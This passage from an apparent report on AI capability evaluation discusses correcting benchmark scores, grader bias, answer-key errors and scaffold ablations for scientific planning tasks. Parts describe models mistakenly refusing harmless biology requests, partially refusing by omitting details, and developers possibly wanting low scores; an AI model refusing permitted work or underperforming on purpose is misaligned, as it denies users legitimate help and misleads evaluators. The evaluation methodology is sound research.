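METR lists three signs that a failure caused by a model's habits is spurious: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct it, a model such as GPT-4 should be able to learn to identify it accurately, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. Someone can probably correct a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but METR would call the failure real if the model is sometimes too confident and sometimes too cautious, because its judgment is poor. Partial refusals are harder to catch than either kind of failure, because a model may answer but leave out details it treats as risky, and the grader then sees only a vague plan.

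Evaluators also need to read successful runs, since a bug can give credit for a wrong answer. METR is stricter about removing credit than about restoring it, because a developer may want a low score. It advises changing and rerunning such a task only if there is a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task find it significantly easier than before.

This takes a lot of reading. The AI Security Institute generates thousands of transcripts in its evaluations, according to *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, and BenchBench-Protocol produced 13,410 answers from nine models. A practical compromise would be to have software sort the answers into refusals, unreadable answers, unusually short answers and the rest, and people read a random sample from each group. Ideally, the readers wouldn't know which setup produced each answer.

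### Correcting the BenchBench-Protocol scores

Sivakumar and colleagues gave a score of zero to every attempt that ended in a refusal or a misformatted response. Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models had no such attempts, but the other five did. A simple correction is

corrected score = reported score ÷ share of attempts that were valid

GLM 5.2 misformatted 181 of its 1,490 attempts, or 12.1%, so its corrected score is 36.9% ÷ 0.879, or about 42.0%.

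| Model | Invalid attempts | Reported score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 4.2% (misformatted) | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Inkling | 1.9% (misformatted) | 39.4% | 40.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.7% (misformatted) | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.1% (misformatted) | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.1% (refusals) | 34.1% | 36.7% |

GLM 5.2 rises from eighth place to fifth. Kimi K3 passes GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 47.1%, but this change of order means little because Sivakumar and colleagues found the two statistically indistinguishable on single attempts.

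The correction assumes that the invalid attempts would have scored as well, on average, as the model's valid ones. If they would have averaged x instead, then

corrected score = reported score + invalid share × x

For GLM 5.2, the result is 39.3% if x is 20% and 44.2% if x is 60%. Kimi K3 passes GPT-5.6 Sol only if x is above about 34%. The assumption fails if invalid answers are concentrated on certain kinds of task. For example, long, complicated plans may be more likely to break the format and harder to get right. Dividing by the valid share would then correct too much.

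A better method is to average the valid attempts on each task first and then average across tasks. This accounts for some tasks being harder than others, as long as the model gave at least one valid answer to each. Sivakumar and colleagues report invalid answers by model but not by task, so readers can't do this from the paper. Even with a breakdown by task, the method might not work for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its 106 refusals could be one refusal on each of 106 tasks, or refusals on all ten attempts at about eleven tasks. In the second case, there would be no evidence of how well it could plan those tasks.

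The best way to handle misformatted answers is METR's, which is to find the cause and rerun the attempts. The cause may be the hosting service rather than the model. All three open models ran through one hosting company, Baseten, and produced misformatted answers, whereas the Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' own services and produced none. That could be a coincidence, but it is worth checking before describing GLM 5.2 as unreliable.

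The zeros also affect estimates of how much repeated attempts help. GLM 5.2 gains the most of the nine models, with an expected best score in ten attempts of 54.9%, 18.1 points above its single-attempt score. If the broken answers were spread across many tasks, about 5 of those points come from avoiding them rather than from finding better plans.

### Refusals and the deployed product

Refusals are a particular problem in biology and chemistry because the same techniques can serve ordinary research and weapons work. A model with no information about the user may refuse a harmless request to grow a microbe or purify a protein. The BenchBench-Protocol tasks come from changes that scientists made in their own work, so most of Gemini 3.6 Flash's refusals were probably mistaken. Not all of them were on microbiology tasks. The benchmark has 14 such tasks, or 140 attempts per model. If all 106 refusals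 had been among those attempts, the model could have averaged at most 24% on them, but it averaged 31.0%.

When a model refuses, a safety evaluator can't tell whether it could have written the plan, which is the main question. Developers can test internal versions that don't refuse, as Anthropic did in the influence-campaign test. Outside evaluators can often test only the public product. They can report refusals separately, but a high refusal rate is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

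A good argument for leaving the score uncorrected is that users also get refusals and broken answers. A laboratory that feeds GLM 5.2's plans straight into other software might lose one in eight of them. For a laboratory choosing between models, the uncorrected 36.9% may describe the product better than the corrected 42.0%.

The strength of this argument depends on what users do after a failed answer. If GLM 5.2's failures are independent, one retry after each broken answer would bring its expected score to 41.4%, nearly the corrected figure. A person might also be able to read a plan that the grading software rejected. Retrying is less likely to help with refusals, because the model may well refuse the same question again. For someone whose work often triggers refusals, even the uncorrected score could be too high.

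### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started an argument in June 2025 about whether a set of failed plans showed a limit in the models or a fault in the test. The plans were solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, a block-stacking puzzle and River Crossing. A program can check these solutions move by move. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The researchers made each puzzle gradually larger and analysed 25 answers per model at each size, leaving out any in the wrong format.

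Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size for every reasoning model they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

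Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test was at fault. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the full solution to the 12-disk Tower of Hanoi but not the 13-disk one. Models sometimes stopped early and wrote that this was to keep the answer short. River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat has no solution, yet models scored zero for not solving it. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and nearly all the programs worked, though there were only a few trials. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors, according to the AI news site The Decoder, but its point about unsolvable puzzles was correct.

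In METR's terms, Lawsen was arguing that the failures were spurious. Those on unsolvable puzzles clearly were, and Apple's revised paper leaves these puzzles out, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The output limit is a much weaker explanation. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4% of the limit. Lawsen accepts in the reply that accuracy collapsed well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues also looked for the first wrong move, as a transcript reader would. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50, long before the model could have reached the limit.

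Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each puzzle ten times. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed at about eight disks or more. In River Crossing, it reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-seat boat but struggled to move four or five pairs with a three-seat boat. The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across. The five-pair puzzle has very few solutions. The results support Lawsen's point about the unsolvable puzzles and Apple's claim that some failures are real.

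Researchers still disagree about what the real failures are. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three models a simple rule for each Tower of Hanoi move, so they had nothing to work out. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors that build up until they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task c, a noise rate r, and the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it becomes

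accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The model's method is the same at all three lengths, although the fall looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning. The LEAD result complicates this account a little, because o4-mini's errors in the Tower of Hanoi were mostly wrong choices of move, though accumulated noise could cause those too.

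Part of the dispute was about which setups to allow, the set E in the definition of an elicitation gap. Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs and other tools because they wanted to study the model's own reasoning. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge the model alone when even ordinary chatbots have such tools. If tools are allowed, the gap is large. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of models that completed a task of more than a million steps, about the length of a 20-disk puzzle. *REPOT* (2026) had newer models write programs for the same four kinds of puzzle. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 mini scored 86.3% this way, and 95.0% when the software could repair a failed solution from a checkpoint.

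A later model, GPT-5-mini, also did fairly well without help. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), it solved 73% of a set of increasingly complex Tower of Hanoi puzzles alone and 91% with the paper's planning system.

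## Checking the grading of plans

The grader can give the wrong mark even to a complete, readable plan. Scientists choose among published methods based on their experience, budget and equipment, and no rubric can list every workable combination.

Suppose one criterion in the coverslip example is to check that the microscope can focus through the plastic plate. One model never mentions a check but recommends a plate with a thin glass bottom, which solves the problem. A literal grader gives it no credit, which makes the model look worse than it is. Another model writes "wash gently" but then tells the scientist to empty the plate by flicking it over a sink, which could throw out many of the cells. It still gets full credit for washing, so it looks better than it is.

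BenchBench-Protocol is open to the first error because each rubric comes from the changes one scientist made, and another competent scientist might have made different ones. Sivakumar and colleagues observe that models do worse when a task depends on what an expert would consider the "most likely" or "best" approach. The scores alone can't show whether the models lack an expert's intuition or are losing credit for reasonable alternatives.

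### The petunia task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into both problems in late 2024 with its Long-Form Tasks, an early method for grading long scientific plans. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink illustrate the method in *Long-Form Tasks* with a harmless example, in which the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. A good plan puts the gene in the chloroplasts, small compartments in plant cells that have their own DNA. Petunias inherit chloroplasts from the mother plant, so pollen is unlikely to spread the gene.

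The model grader scores each plan from 0 to 10 by checking the requirements for each level in order, stopping at the first level whose requirements the plan doesn't fully meet. To get at least 1, the plan has to identify the enzyme that the pesticide disables and put the gene for a resistant version in the chloroplast DNA. Higher levels require laboratory detail and advice on what to do if a step goes wrong. A plan counts as "feasible" if it scores 5 or more, and a lower score means it lacks something essential.

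Two plans can therefore both get a ladder score of 2 because they lack the same component, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. For this reason, Pencharz and colleagues also give partial credits, worth 1 to 4 points per requirement, for everything a plan gets right. The choice of score affects the measured elicitation gap. A prompt that supplied only the missing component would raise one plan's ladder score by 1 and the other's by 6, but would add the same partial credits to both.

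Pencharz and colleagues ran the grader ten times on each plan and took the median, so that one odd result would have little effect. They also prompted the models in three ways: to answer once, to revise the plan after some fixed general questions, or to revise it after criticism from a second copy of the same model. The models worked from memory, with web search, or with relevant papers that experts had chosen and put in the prompt.

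The grader rated 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% of those from the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Outside information made little difference to o1-preview's plans, but the chosen papers raised the estimated likelihood of success of Claude's plans by 30%. Human experts then checked a small sample of the plans rated feasible and downgraded more than 70% of that sample. Huang and colleagues' graders were also too generous with research plans.

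The petunia plans often specified only a generic vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The rubric required a named vector, but the grader often gave credit for a generic one. The experts applied the rubric as written, so they showed that the grader had misapplied it, but not that the plans would have failed. Pencharz and colleagues themselves question whether naming the vector makes much difference to success. Taking the median of ten gradings couldn't correct the grader's error, because a median removes occasional mistakes but not one that the grader makes nearly every time.

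Reducing the 86% by 70% would also be wrong, because a downgraded plan could still score 5 or more. The experts checked only plans that had passed, so they could find undeserved credit but not good plans that the grader had failed. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that a valid method missing from the rubric will get a low score.

AISI has since strengthened its checks. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it used two grading models, compared the protocols with a baseline from PhD-level experts, and tested selected protocols in a laboratory to validate the rubric scores. It said that checking its model graders was still a significant focus. By late November 2026, its blog had listed no newer account of the Long-Form Tasks.

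### What happens when the grader changes

Sivakumar and colleagues regraded 20 BenchBench-Protocol tasks with Claude Opus 5 instead of GPT-5.6 Terra, using the same grading instructions.

| Model that wrote the answers | Terra's grade | Opus 5's grade | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.0% | 65.6% | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.6% | 54.9% | +7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.5% | 51.3% | +4.8 |
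| Kimi K3 | 43.2% | 49.8% | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 47.9% | +5.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 39.1% | 43.2% | +4.1 |
| Inkling | 38.3% | 44.2% | +5.9 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.5% | 33.0% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29.5% | 33.8% | +4.3 |
| Average | 41.4% | 47.1% | +5.7 |

Sivakumar and colleagues report no significant difference between the graders. This seems inconsistent with their results, because none of the nine confidence intervals includes zero. The top five models stayed in the same order, though, and only two pairs of lower-ranked models swapped places.

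The two graders gave the same mark 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level. This sounds like close agreement, but one level is worth half the credit for a criterion. Let x be the share of marks on which Opus 5 was more generous and y the share on which it was stricter. If all criteria had equal weight, then

x + y = 18.8%

(x − y) × 0.5 = 5.7%

which gives x = 15.1% and y = 3.7%. About four in five disagreements went in the same direction. Random disagreements would have mostly cancelled out in the average, although they matter more when an evaluator keeps only the best of several attempts.

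When Opus 5 regraded the answers, it raised its own score by 10.6 points and the other eight models' scores by an average of 5.1. Opus 5 may favour its own answers, or Terra may be too strict with them. Terra doesn't seem to favour itself, because its answers gained 4.8 points, close to the average, when Opus 5 regraded them. They should have gained unusually little if Terra had favoured them.

These changes are as large as some elicitation gains. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model on its cybersecurity tasks and gained nearly 10 points. That is close to the 11.2 points that GPT-6 Astra gained from more reasoning on BenchBench-Cloning. A team that graded its baseline with Terra and its new setup with Opus 5 could report a gain of 5 to 10 points without improving the plans.

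Using the same grader for both setups removes only the part of this error that affects them equally. On BenchBench-Protocol, changing the grader raised GLM 5.2's score by 2.5 points and Opus 5's by 10.6, so the effect depends on the answers being graded. A new prompt could change the plans in a way that raises one grader's scores more than the other's, and the measured gain would then depend on the grader.

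Graders can agree much more closely than this. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had models grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Among the six cheaper graders, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders only 0.2%. Lin also tried Claude Opus 5, which graded generously on BenchBench-Protocol but was slightly stricter than the other graders here, so it doesn't always grade generously.

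The exams' official answers probably explain much of this agreement. When Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, nothing measurable changed. When Lin removed both, scores rose by 7.4 points and agreement fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the graders are interchangeable. BenchBench-Protocol's grader receives the rubric but not the scientist's modified protocol. Including that protocol might make the grading more consistent, but could also lower the scores of plans that take another valid route.

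Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a statistical framework for separating such effects, which AISI published. A simplified version for an elicitation study would be

score = average + grader effect + setup effect + (grader × setup) effect + length effect

The grader effect is a grader's general leniency, which cancels out when the same grader marks both setups. The grader × setup effect is the part of the gain that depends on who is grading, so it doesn't cancel out. Estimating it requires at least two graders who each mark answers from both setups. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework on simulated scores.

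### Long answers

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) list a preference for long answers among the known weaknesses of model graders, along with sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and a preference for their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures the preference for length in medical answers. For the same question and grader, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average in one test, and about three places higher in another that used six-turn conversations.

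Longer plans may deserve some of their higher scores, since a plan that gives volumes, controls and a fallback for each risky step will be longer than one that doesn't. Lin also found that longer answers to the same exam question scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But the models that generally wrote more did not score higher overall, which suggests that the graders were rewarding content rather than length. This is hard to confirm because the experiment had no human graders.

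Some benchmarks correct for length with a fixed deduction. HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, uses a formula that the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives as

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

where a score of 1 is full marks. An answer of 4,400 characters loses 7.1 points out of 100, and one of 3,100 loses 3.2. Developers can tune for this rule. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose makers instructed it to cut filler but keep doses, thresholds and warning signs. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which is worth 4.7 points under the formula even if the medical content stays the same.

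Other corrections for length use the answers themselves. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets the neutral length at the median for the ten models it tests, so a model's adjusted score depends partly on which other models were tested. *NoeVera* (2026), which compares AI systems on research tasks, estimates how scores rise with length within each task and then calculates what each system would have scored at 1,240 words. This changed scores by less than one point out of 100 and did not change the ranking. All these corrections can also lower the score of a plan that is longer because it is better.

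### Wrong answer keys

Sometimes the grader follows its instructions, but the instructions are wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) divides invalid questions into those with ambiguous wording, those with a wrong official answer, and those with faulty grading, such as accepting "4" but not "4.00".

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit six benchmarks with short, checkable answers. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 were faults in the question or official answer, 95 were grading faults and only 19 were the model's. In one case, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although it equals the official answer, √6P/18.

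In their best-known result, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the reviewers dropped 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. But the reviewers examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. The model went from about 96 correct answers out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so the score rose because there were fewer questions, while the number of correct answers stayed roughly the same. If the reviewers had also checked the questions the model passed, they would presumably have dropped some of those too. AISI's experts did the opposite with the petunia plans and checked only those that had passed.

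The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter physics, is more convincing because experts reviewed every question regardless of how the model had answered. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Two other audits found many faults in Humanity's Last Exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the benchmark's 2,500 questions as released. They repaired 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had an official answer that was wrong or physically impossible.

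The effect can be much smaller. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 medical answer keys, mostly for questions that leading models disagreed on or that every model had missed. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised scores by only two or three points and barely changed the ranking.

A rubric for a plan can contain more errors than a single short reference answer, though each error affects the score less. If a share f of the credit is out of reach under both setups, a true gain of g points will be measured as about (1 − f) × g. With f at 15%, a ten-point gain would be measured as 8.5 points. The distortion is worse if a faulty criterion rewards a common mistake, because a better-prompted model then loses credit for avoiding that mistake.

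### How well experts agree

Experts don't always agree with each other either. In the physics audit, two reviewers looked at 196 of the cases and gave the same label to 140 of them, or 71%. A third review settled the rest. The two reviewers had seen a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have made their labels more alike.

For graded answers, a common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

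α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one group of tasks in *NoeVera*, the two human graders had an alpha of 0.79 with each other, and the model graders had an alpha of 0.78 with the humans. The sample was small, at 36 answers. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) reports that AISI typically got 0.75 to 0.90 on its shorter science questions. The best result this kind of check can show is probably that a model grader agrees with an expert about as well as a second expert does.

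Alpha can be high even when one grader is more lenient than the other. Suppose the plans' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and one grader gives every plan exactly 5.7 points more than the other. The observed disagreement, measured as the average squared difference, is 5.7², or about 32. The disagreement expected by chance is about 816, so alpha is 0.96. An evaluator therefore also needs to compare the graders' average scores, as AISI does.

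### Checks before believing a gain

When a new scaffold raises a model's BenchBench-Protocol score by 8 points with Terra as the grader, the simplest check is to have a second grader mark the answers from both setups. The second grader should come from a different model family than Terra and the model under test. If the gain falls to 2 points, it depends mostly on the grader.

Each grader should also score a blank answer and a plan known to be good. Lin's six main graders gave zero to all 432 blank answers and an average of 99% to the official answers. For BenchBench-Protocol, the good plan could be the scientist's own modification, written out as an answer. Since the rubric came from that modification, a result well below 100% would suggest a fault in the rubric or the grader.

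Next, experts should grade a sample of plans from both setups without knowing which is which. The sample needs to include plans with low scores as well as high ones, so that it can reveal errors in both directions. The evaluator can then correct the overall result:

corrected gain = grader's gain on all tasks + (experts' gain on the sample − grader's gain on the sample)

If the grader finds a gain of 8 points overall and 7 on the sample, while the experts find 4 on the sample, the corrected gain is 8 + (4 − 7) = 5 points.

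AISI typically has experts grade 50 answers per test when a new model is much stronger than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, because a grader that scores weaker models' answers well may misjudge the new model's. With 50 plans from each setup and a standard deviation of 15 points in the difference between expert and grader scores, the correction has a standard error of 15 × √(2 ÷ 50), or 3 points. A sample of this size is enough to detect a large bias but not one of a point or two.

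To check whether length explains the scaffold's higher score, the evaluator can give both setups the same word limit and compare them again. The evaluator can also require the plain model to write as much as the scaffolded one. If this alone produces 6 points of the scaffold's 8-point gain, the scaffold has added little beyond a request for more detail.

Finally, scientists should take the same test with the same tools, and the grader should mark their answers without knowing who wrote them. BenchBench-Protocol has no expert baseline, and an expert's score could be well below 100%. On AISI's open-ended questions, experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI also found that when people were paid a fixed amount for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, some typed a brief wrong answer to a hard question and moved on. Many such answers would make the baseline too low and the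 model look better by comparison.

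## Changing the instructions, the reading material and the agent software

An evaluator who can't retrain a model can still change the wording of the request, the papers the model reads and the scaffold that runs it. In the coverslip example, the plainest prompt only asks the model to adapt the protocol to a 96-well plate. Fuller instructions would list what the answer should cover, such as volumes, washing, imaging and controls. A worked example would give the model a good adaptation of another protocol to imitate.

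The evaluator could also attach three papers on staining cells in plates, or give the model a search tool and let it find papers itself. With a search tool, the scaffold often runs a ReAct loop, where the model alternates between writing thoughts and calling tools until it is ready to answer. In a staged workflow, the scaffold splits the job into parts, so the model might first choose the plate and reagents, for example, and then write the steps.

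### Changing one thing at a time

Evaluators often make these changes together. An agent with a search tool usually gets a longer prompt than a plain model and several turns to think. If the agent scores 12 points higher than a model given a one-line prompt, the evaluator can't tell whether searching helped. One solution is to test a series of setups, each adding one change to the previous setup.

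The order in which an evaluator adds changes can affect how much each one seems to help. Suppose a model scores 50% with a plain prompt, 54% with fuller instructions, 52% with search and 60% with both. If the evaluator adds the instructions first, they seem to add 4 points and search 6. If search comes first, it seems to add 2 points and the instructions 8. Testing all four combinations shows that 4 of the 10 points appear only when the model has both. Six changes would produce 64 combinations, so it is more practical to test only the pairs that seem likely to affect each other.

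### Instructions and a worked example

Huang and colleagues used four increasingly elaborate setups on Idea2Plan, a test in which models turn 200 research ideas into plans. The first prompt is a single sentence asking for a detailed plan, followed by the section titles. The second adds a full template and general instructions, such as filling in every section and including the resources needed. The third adds one example plan, the same for every idea. The fourth is a ReAct agent that can search for papers and read summaries of them. Each model wrote three plans per idea in each setup, and the scores are averages.

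| Model | One-line prompt | Fuller instructions | Worked example | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 19.3% | 22.3% | 23.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.3% | 34.7% | 36.6% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.7% | 40.9% | 42.8% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 38.4% | 40.8% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 37.9% | 37.8% | 35.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.7% | 47.9% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.5% | 61.1% |
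| GPT-5 | 62.0% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 61.9% |

From the one-line prompt to the agent, GPT-4.1 gained 12.5 points and GPT-5 lost 0.1. Only part of GPT-4.1's gain came from having tools, because the agent's prompt also contains the template and the example plan. Compared with the third setup, which is the right baseline for the tools, the gain was 6.6 points. The other 5.9, nearly half of the rise, came from instructions and an example that anyone could paste into a chat window.

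The scores for each section of the plan show what the different ingredients did for GPT-4.1:

| Section of the plan | Gain from fuller instructions | Gain from the example | Gain from the agent's tools and loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | +3.3 | +1.2 | +5.4 |
| Key literature | +1.3 | +0.3 | +11.6 |
| Methods | +0.7 | +3.2 | +6.8 |
| Experiments | +0.3 | +2.5 | +8.8 |
| Resources and ethics | +11.7 | +4.8 | +0.4 |
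| Average | +3.5 | +2.4 | +6.6 |

About two thirds of GPT-4.1's gain from fuller instructions came from the section on resources and ethics. The model presumably knew that a project needs computers and that data have licences, but it wrote little about either until asked. This is an elicitation gap, but a scientist who wanted better experiments would hardly notice the improvement. The same instructions raised GPT-5's score for resources and ethics by 7.4 points and lowered its score for literature by 3.8.

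Plan length may also explain part of the gains. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher when Huang and colleagues had them write longer plans. However, GPT-5 stayed ahead of the other models even when its plans were short.

### Papers the model finds and papers it is given

The Idea2Plan agent can make up to five searches and read summaries of up to five papers. It doesn't get full papers because they take up a lot of space and seemed to lower scores in small trials. The search tool hides the paper that the idea came from, every paper that cites it and anything published after the conference deadline. These filters were needed because ordinary search engines could find the original paper from the idea alone.

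Three of the eight models Huang and colleagues tested (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) did better with the agent than with the worked example, although the paper concludes that the agent doesn't beat simpler prompts. They attribute the disappointing cases to models sometimes failing to filter what they find. In one example, the research idea was to use predictions to decide who should receive limited help. Without search, GPT-5 recalled a key line of work on "prediction policy problems", which the original paper also cites. With search, it left that work out and built that part of its reading list from two more-technical papers on choosing policies from data.

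To test whether poor search results were to blame, they gave the models up to three well-chosen papers instead. GPT-4.1 rose from 35.2% to 38.7%, and GPT-5 from 61.3% to 61.5%. The size of GPT-4.1's gain is uncertain because its scores for the five sections imply a rise of only about 2 points. GPT-5's literature score fell by 3.9 points even with the chosen papers, so poor search results can't be the whole explanation.

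The choice of papers also gave the models some help that a scientist starting from the bare idea might not have. A language model picked the three papers from the original paper's reference list, with instructions to favour the methods that paper builds on and the datasets or baselines it uses. The gain was therefore measured with a version of E that includes some knowledge of the answer, although much less than the one-sentence hints in LabBench.

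*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares giving models papers with having them find their own, and it covers many more models. Each model proposes one testable hypothesis in a paragraph of 80 to 150 words, which is a smaller task than writing a full plan. In one setup, the model reads the titles and abstracts of a fixed set of papers. In the other, it gets only the name of a research area and up to ten calls to a search tool. Three model graders score each hypothesis from 1 to 10 on five qualities, with originality weighted most heavily.

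Across the 28 models in the main comparison, searching raised the average score by 0.34 points. Mo and colleagues ran two more setups to find out why. In the first, models had neither papers nor search and scored about as well as with the fixed set of papers, so having papers to read added almost nothing in itself. In the second, called "replay", each model was given the papers it had found in its own search as a fixed reading list. Replay scored only 0.08 points above the original fixed set, a difference that could be chance. The other 0.26 points came from doing the search rather than from the papers found.

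The replay is a good design for any study of search, because it holds the reading material constant and changes only how the model gets it. The cause of the remaining 0.26 points is still unclear, because a searching model also has several turns to develop its idea, and Mo and colleagues did not test extra turns without search. The gain was in feasibility (+1.21), clarity (+0.63) and specificity (+0.58), while originality did not improve. Feasibility and specificity may be more useful than originality for laboratory protocols, which rarely need to be original.

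### Splitting the work into stages

Search can also make plans worse. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, built a benchmark called SCOPE from 300 machine-learning papers. The model receives a paper's research question, related work and proposed method, and must design experiments to test the method. Half of the 30 points are for choosing which experiments to run: the main test, tests that remove one part of the method at a time, and further analyses. The other half are for choosing suitable datasets, baselines and metrics. A made-up dataset gets a zero for that part of the plan.

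Web search made no significant difference for five of the seven models. GPT-5.2's score fell from 18.22 to 16.77. It gained 0.52 points in total for its choices of datasets, baselines and metrics, but lost 1.97 for its experiments. DeepSeek-V3.2's total hardly changed, but its rate of serious errors, such as invented datasets, rose from 7.67% to 14.00%. Liu and colleagues think that unfiltered search results interfere with the model's reasoning about the experiments.

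The OptED workflow separates choosing datasets and baselines from designing experiments. In the first stage, the model searches for datasets and baselines and chooses among them. In the second, it takes those choices as given and designs the experiments. In the third, it assembles the finished plan. Each stage has its own tools and starts with a fresh context, so pages of search results from the first stage don't clutter the second.

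Within a stage, the model works in a loop of thinking, acting and looking at the result. It builds the plan through small edits, such as adding one dataset, and must record a reason for each. There are also written rules for good design and a checklist at the end of each stage. Liu and colleagues added these ingredients in turn for three models:

| Setup | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
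| No search | 18.22 | 13.92 | 13.05 |
| Search | 16.77 | 13.76 | 12.88 |
| Search in separate stages | 18.51 | 14.95 | 13.73 |
| Stages and the editing loop | 20.31 | 17.28 | 14.46 |
| Full OptED, with rules and checklists | 20.47 | 17.98 | 14.86 |

Liu and colleagues measure OptED's gains against the setup with search, which gives GPT-5.2 a gain of 3.70 points. But GPT-5.2 scored higher without search, at 18.22, and an evaluator looking for an elicitation gap should use that score as the baseline. The gain is then 2.25 points, or about 19% of the headroom. The stages alone mostly recovered the points lost to search, and the editing loop accounts for most of the remaining gain. By the same stricter comparison, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 1.06 points.

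GPT-5.2 both wrote and graded the plans. If it overrates the kind of plan that OptED produces, the gain is inflated. The workflow's similarity to the rubric may also have raised the scores. Its rules call for tests that change one variable at a time and for analyses that go beyond the main results, and the grading criteria use nearly the same words. The rules can't explain most of the improvement, because removing them lowered the score by only 0.16 to 0.70 points. It is harder to rule out an effect of the workflow's stages, which follow the rubric's division between resources and experiments.

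OptED also makes many model calls, while the baseline writes its plan in one pass. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation, and measuring how much would require a comparison at equal computation. The fall in serious errors is probably the most convincing result. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate dropped from 14.00% with plain search to 4.33% with the stages alone and 2.67% with the full workflow. Whether a dataset exists is a factual question, so this measure depends less on the grader's taste than the other scores do.

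### Can scaffolds matter as little as 1.5%?

A much larger experiment seems to show that scaffolds hardly matter. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on Corral, a benchmark covering eight kinds of scientific work. In one, the agent adds reagents to a simulated solution to identify its metal ions. In others, it plans the synthesis of a molecule, sets up simulations of melting or operates a real atomic force microscope. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds.

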